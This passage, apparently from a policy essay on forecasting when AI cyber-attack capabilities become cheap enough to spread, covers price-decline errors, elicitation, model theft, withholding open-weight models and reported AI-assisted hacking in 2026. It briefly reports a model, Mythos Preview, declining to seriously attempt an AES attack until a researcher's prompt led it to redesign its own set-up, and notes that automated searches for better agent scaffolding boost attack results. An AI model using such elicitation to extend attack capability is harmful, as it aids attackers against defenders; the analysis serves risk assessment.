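| Checking left out | Each discovery needs $500 of human checking | 3 months too early |
| Weak elicitation | A better set-up halves the cost | 3 months too late |
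| Provider markup | Attackers can run a model for a fifth of the list price | 7.5 months too late |
| Jump at a new release | A new model cuts the price fivefold beyond the trend | 7.5 months too late |
| Theft | Someone steals the model tomorrow | about 22 months too late |

An error in the estimated rate of price decline shifts the forecast date more in longer forecasts. For a budget of $10 instead of $1,000, the error from leaked questions doubles to about 11 months. A constant markup still shifts the date by 7.5 months, because it changes the starting price and not the rate. Inflated test scores are therefore the bigger concern in long forecasts, while a sudden release or a theft matters more over the next year.

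Markups will also make a forecast too early if it extends a price decline caused partly by shrinking margins, even though an attacker who runs an open-weight model at cost might already pay less than the list price.

A test set-up that fails to bring out what a model can do (weak elicitation) can hide a capability altogether. Mythos Preview at first would not seriously look for a better attack on AES because it treated the cipher as too well studied. After a researcher told it that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve", Mythos Preview redesigned its own set-up to search for new ideas.

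Attackers can look for better set-ups too. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites an experiment called AgentFlow, in which an automatic search for better surrounding software greatly improved an open-weight model's results. But results from software tuned to one target can exaggerate what attackers would achieve elsewhere. The paper's own system scored nine out of nine, with assistance, after going through five versions developed against the same target.

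Theft doesn't fit the formula. A thief needs suitable hardware but pays nothing for training and faces none of the provider's safeguards. The chance of theft depends on the developer's security, which no price series measures.

### Ord and Denain on the cost of running models

Toby Ord's argument about expensive reasoning models seems to imply that AI capabilities will spread more slowly. As Jean-Stanislas Denain summarises it in Epoch AI's reply, Ord holds that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, mainly teaches them to use longer outputs well. Users must then pay for those outputs every time, whereas a developer can divide training costs among all its customers.

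Ord also argues that this kind of training gives poor returns. On OpenAI's charts for its o1 model, using 100 times more computation to answer questions raised scores on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in training computation raised them only from about 33% to 66%. At half the slope, training would need 10,000 times more computation (100 × 100) to match the first gain. Denain thinks the data are too limited for such a precise figure, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes and better algorithms can change the slope.

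Denain's main objection is that the burden on users doesn't last. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the price of that score fell only about threefold in eight months, or 5.2-fold a year (a log rate of 1.65). Denain estimates a general rate of 5 to 10 times a year. At the upper rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

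Denain adds that benchmarks may exaggerate the decline, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on them but tend to be more brittle elsewhere. A model may also need to be above some minimum size to be a capable general agent. A footnote calls Epoch AI's own range of 9 to 900 less than ideal evidence, partly because it is probably unusually vulnerable to contamination.

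The two positions are compatible because Ord's argument is about the starting price and Denain's is about how fast it falls afterwards. Suppose each year's new capability starts at g times the previous year's starting price, and every price then falls by a factor of f a year. Each new capability takes ln g / ln f years longer than the one before to reach a fixed budget. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of the best available score grows 3- to 18-fold a year. With g = 3 and f = 13, the wait grows by about five months a year. With both at 10, it grows by a year every year, so people on a fixed budget advance half as fast as the frontier.

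If Ord is right about starting prices, people with small budgets fall further behind even though every existing capability keeps getting cheaper. But dangerous capabilities don't have to start out expensive. The first published results on AISI's hardest simulated network included a run that cost about $50.

The fall in price hardly matters to a well-funded attacker. Someone with a million dollars could have paid for the HAWK research on the first day, but the main obstacle was that Anthropic had not released the model to the public. The time until an open-weight model matches that model predicts this attacker's access better than any price trend. Price still determines how many groups can afford to try and how often. A million dollars buys 10 searches at $100,000 each, or 1,000 at $1,000.

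### When a fixed level stops mattering

A lead-time forecast follows a fixed level of capability, but the best models keep improving while that level spreads. Fogelson and colleagues ask when developers on a fixed budget effectively catch up. They compare a "meek" developer, whose spending stays constant, with a leading one, whose spending grows exponentially. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, so the effective training compute of both grows exponentially, by a factor of a per year for the meek developer and a larger factor, b, for the leader. If P(C) is performance with compute C, the measure is meek when

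P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t grows

for every starting amount C₀ and every b > a > 1. Any measure that rises with compute but has a maximum meets this condition, because both developers eventually get close to the maximum. A measure without a maximum generally meets it only if it grows more slowly than log log C. At exactly that rate, the gap settles at the constant ln(ln b / ln a). Fogelson and colleagues call measures that don't meet the condition "mighty".

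The same models can look very different on two such measures. Suppose each step of a task carries a 5% risk of a fatal error today, and that this risk halves every year for the meek developer and falls by a factor of four every year for the leader. The table shows the success rate of each developer's models on a 10-step task and the number of steps they can complete half the time.

| Year | Success, meek | Success, leader | Steps, meek | Steps, leader |
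|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 14 | 14 |
| 1 | 78% | 88% | 27 | 55 |
| 3 | 94% | 99% | 111 | 887 |
| 6 | 99.2% | 99.99% | 887 | about 57,000 |

The gap in success rates first widens and then almost disappears, while the gap in task length grows from twofold after one year to 64-fold after six.

The success rate is the better guide to dangers that depend on reaching a fixed level of capability. One example from Fogelson and colleagues is guiding a novice through key steps of work on a weapon. A better model elsewhere doesn't make that help less dangerous, so it makes sense to forecast when the fixed level becomes affordable. But in a contest with defenders, a fixed level can lose its value. By the time a search like the one on HAWK costs $1,000, designers may have checked their schemes with much stronger models. Those checks protect only people who run them and install the fixes,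 so old systems that nobody maintains stay exposed.

The result describes the long run and gives no dates. It also assumes that improvements in chips and algorithms reach everyone. If leading developers keep their methods secret, the others catch up more slowly. On a measure with a maximum, they still catch up eventually, as long as some progress is shared.

### The cost of being early or late

If a planner expects a capability to spread sooner than it does, governments may adopt expensive, unnecessary restrictions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* cites nuclear weapons, where controls have required inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those controls were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, whereas a published model is only a set of files. If the planner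 expects the spread too late, defences won't be ready, and nobody can recall the files.

A standard result from inventory planning shows how these costs should affect the date. Let c be the cost of each month of preparing too early and h the cost of each month of being late. The total expected cost is lowest if preparations are ready when the chance that the capability has spread reaches c / (c + h). Suppose, for illustration, that the five rates in the HAWK table are equally likely. If a month's delay costs nine times as much as a month of early preparation, the planner should be ready when that chance reaches 10%, which is in 8 months. If the costs are equal, the answer is 22 months. If being early costs three times as much as being late, it is 34 months.

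Planners therefore don't need to agree on one forecast for every decision. Testing models and fixing software cost little compared with the harm they may prevent, and they are useful even if the danger comes late, so planners should schedule them using the earliest credible forecast. Restrictions on publishing or owning models need stronger evidence.

It also matters whom a restriction delays. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the decision to publish an open-weight model based on each group's chance of finding a substitute. Suppose a state agency has a 90% chance of finding one within a year, an amateur has a 30% chance, and the model or its substitute is worth q to either. If the model is withheld, their expected values are 0.9q and 0.3q. Publishing it would add 0.1q for the agency and 0.7q for the amateur, so withholding mainly delays the amateur. A forecast that predicts a capability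 will spread later than it does understates both chances and makes withholding look more effective than it is.

Substitutes for a restricted model can appear quickly. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* notes that Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated network, in April 2026. On 30 April, AISI published results for a second developer's model, which also completed the network and scored 71.4% on expert cyber tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos. The paper concludes that restricting one model delays specific attacks on specific products for longer than it delays access to that class of capability. However, the second model was also closed, so its developer could still refuse dangerous requests.

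### Reported misuse in 2026

The best available count of AI-assisted attacks is rising quickly. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 27 attacks in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 200, 2.5 times the 2025 figure. Reports in which AI did some of the attack work rose from 13 of 80 in 2025 to 79 of 177 in 2026. The database counts only published reports, so greater interest in the subject would raise the numbers even if the number of attacks stayed constant. It grades 146 of its 289 entries since 2023 as confirmed and 33 as suspected.

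Polls do not show a similar rise among the public. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* compares June and September 2026 surveys by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos and finds no detectable increase in the share of US adults affected. By contrast, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cyber incidents nearly tripled in six months as AI tools spread* (2026) relays a post on X that credits a "Rand Group" with an estimate that annualised incidents rose from 3,500 to almost 10,000. The post doesn't define what counts as an incident, so the estimate deserves little weight.

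Both could still be true. If each of the 6,500 extra incidents a year affected 1,000 different US adults, they would reach about 0.6% of adults each quarter, which an ordinary poll could easily miss. Polls also provide little information about attacks on companies when customers never hear about the attacks.

Disclosures of serious software flaws have risen far above their previous record of roughly 490 a month, but Epoch AI (2026) cautions that more people may also be looking for flaws. Defenders find many of them, and Anthropic says its Project Glasswing alone has identified more than 10,000 high- and critical-severity flaws. A fall in the price of finding flaws can therefore help attackers or defenders, depending on who finds a flaw first and how quickly the fix reaches users.

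These figures can't directly test a price forecast because they don't record what attackers spent or whether a lower price made an attack possible. Only 119 of the incident database's 289 entries identify the model, so for most attacks we can't tell whether the attacker used an open-weight or a closed model.
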